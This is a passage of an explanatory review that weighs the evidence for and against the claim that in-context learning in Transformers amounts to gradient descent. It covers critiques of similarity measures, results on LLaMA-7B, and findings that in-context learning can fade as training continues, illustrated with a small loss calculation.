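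Their experiments compared in-context learning with finetuning on the same examples, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification datasets. In the two models, in-context learning corrected 86% and 89% of the errors that finetuning corrected. However, it was also much more accurate than finetuning. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the smaller model scored 92.7% with examples in the prompt, 73.9% after finetuning and 70.5% with neither. In-context learning must therefore have fixed at least 75% of the model's original errors on SST-2, so a large overlap with finetuning is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

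Dai and colleagues also measured how similarly the two methods changed the attention outputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. The measure rescales every output to length one before taking differences, which Deutch, Magar and colleagues identified as a flaw in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). If two unrelated random changes are each $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original output $h$, both differences contain the same multiple of $-h$ after rescaling, which gives them a similarity of 0.25.

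Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10. The comparison with untrained models was more damaging, because those cannot have learned any algorithm. Averaged over five datasets, the results were:

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
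| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The attention scores are consistent with some effect of training, but the attention outputs are not. Deutch and colleagues also point out that finetuning updates each layer using gradients from later layers, whereas in-context learning can use only what earlier layers have computed. A version of finetuning with the same restriction matched in-context learning better, but the average similarities over six datasets were still low, at 0.17 and 0.34, up from 0.10 and 0.27.

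Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the existence of weights that implement gradient descent in context does not show that pretraining on natural text produces them. One of their arguments is that full-batch gradient descent ignores the order of the examples, whereas LLaMA-7B's outputs changed when they reordered eight examples in the prompt. Reordering also changed the outputs more in context than it did when they finetuned the model on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

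This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every gradient method. In a language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones. If such a model ran the hand-made construction, each example's residual after the first layer would depend only on the examples before it, and the order of the examples would affect every later step.

The argument from sparsity is weaker. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-made key and query matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. But in linear attention, one can rotate the coordinates of the tokens and adjust the weights to match, which removes the zeros without changing the predictions.

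Shen and colleagues compared finetuning with in-context learning on LLaMA-7B and found clearly different accuracies and output probabilities. Finetuning on eight news examples reached an accuracy of 0.42, and it took 512 examples to reach 0.69. Updating only the value matrix of a single layer gave similar results, but they could not test every part of the model. These experiments are evidence against the idea that in-context learning imitates finetuning of the language model itself. They provide much less evidence about gradient descent on a small model represented in the activations, as in the regression constructions, and Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

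There is better evidence for induction heads in language models. Researchers can identify these heads by what each one attends to, although some change their role later in training.

### In-context learning can fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning can disappear as training continues. They trained Transformers on synthetic data where a model could answer correctly either by using the examples in the prompt or by recalling answers stored in its weights. The models first learned to use the examples and later switched to recall, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

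A small calculation, not taken from the literature, shows how a falling loss can remove a useful ability. Suppose the correct answer has variance 1. Using the prompt gives this answer plus independent noise of variance $s$, and recall gives it exactly. If the model adds the two with weights $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12 (1 - a - b)^2 + \tfrac12\, s\,a^2.$$

Let recall learn more slowly, at a rate $r$ times that of in-context learning. For $s = 0.1$ and $r = 0.01$, $a$ rises to about 0.9 within a few units of time, and the model answers almost entirely from the prompt. Recall then replaces it over a time of about

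$$\frac{1+s}{r s} = 1{,}100.$$

The loss falls throughout, and $a$ ends at zero. With noise of only 0.01, the replacement takes about nine times as long. Without noise it never happens, because the gradient vanishes once $a + b = 1$. In this example, in-context learning appears first because it is quicker to learn than recall, and it fades because it is slightly less accurate.

The smaller regression model of Raventós and colleagues, which turned from ridge regression towards recall when it had few training tasks, fits this pattern.

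A model can run a general algorithm for much of its training without converging to it. To demonstrate convergence, researchers have to keep tracking the model during training well past the point where the algorithm appears, or show that no other solution has a lower loss.
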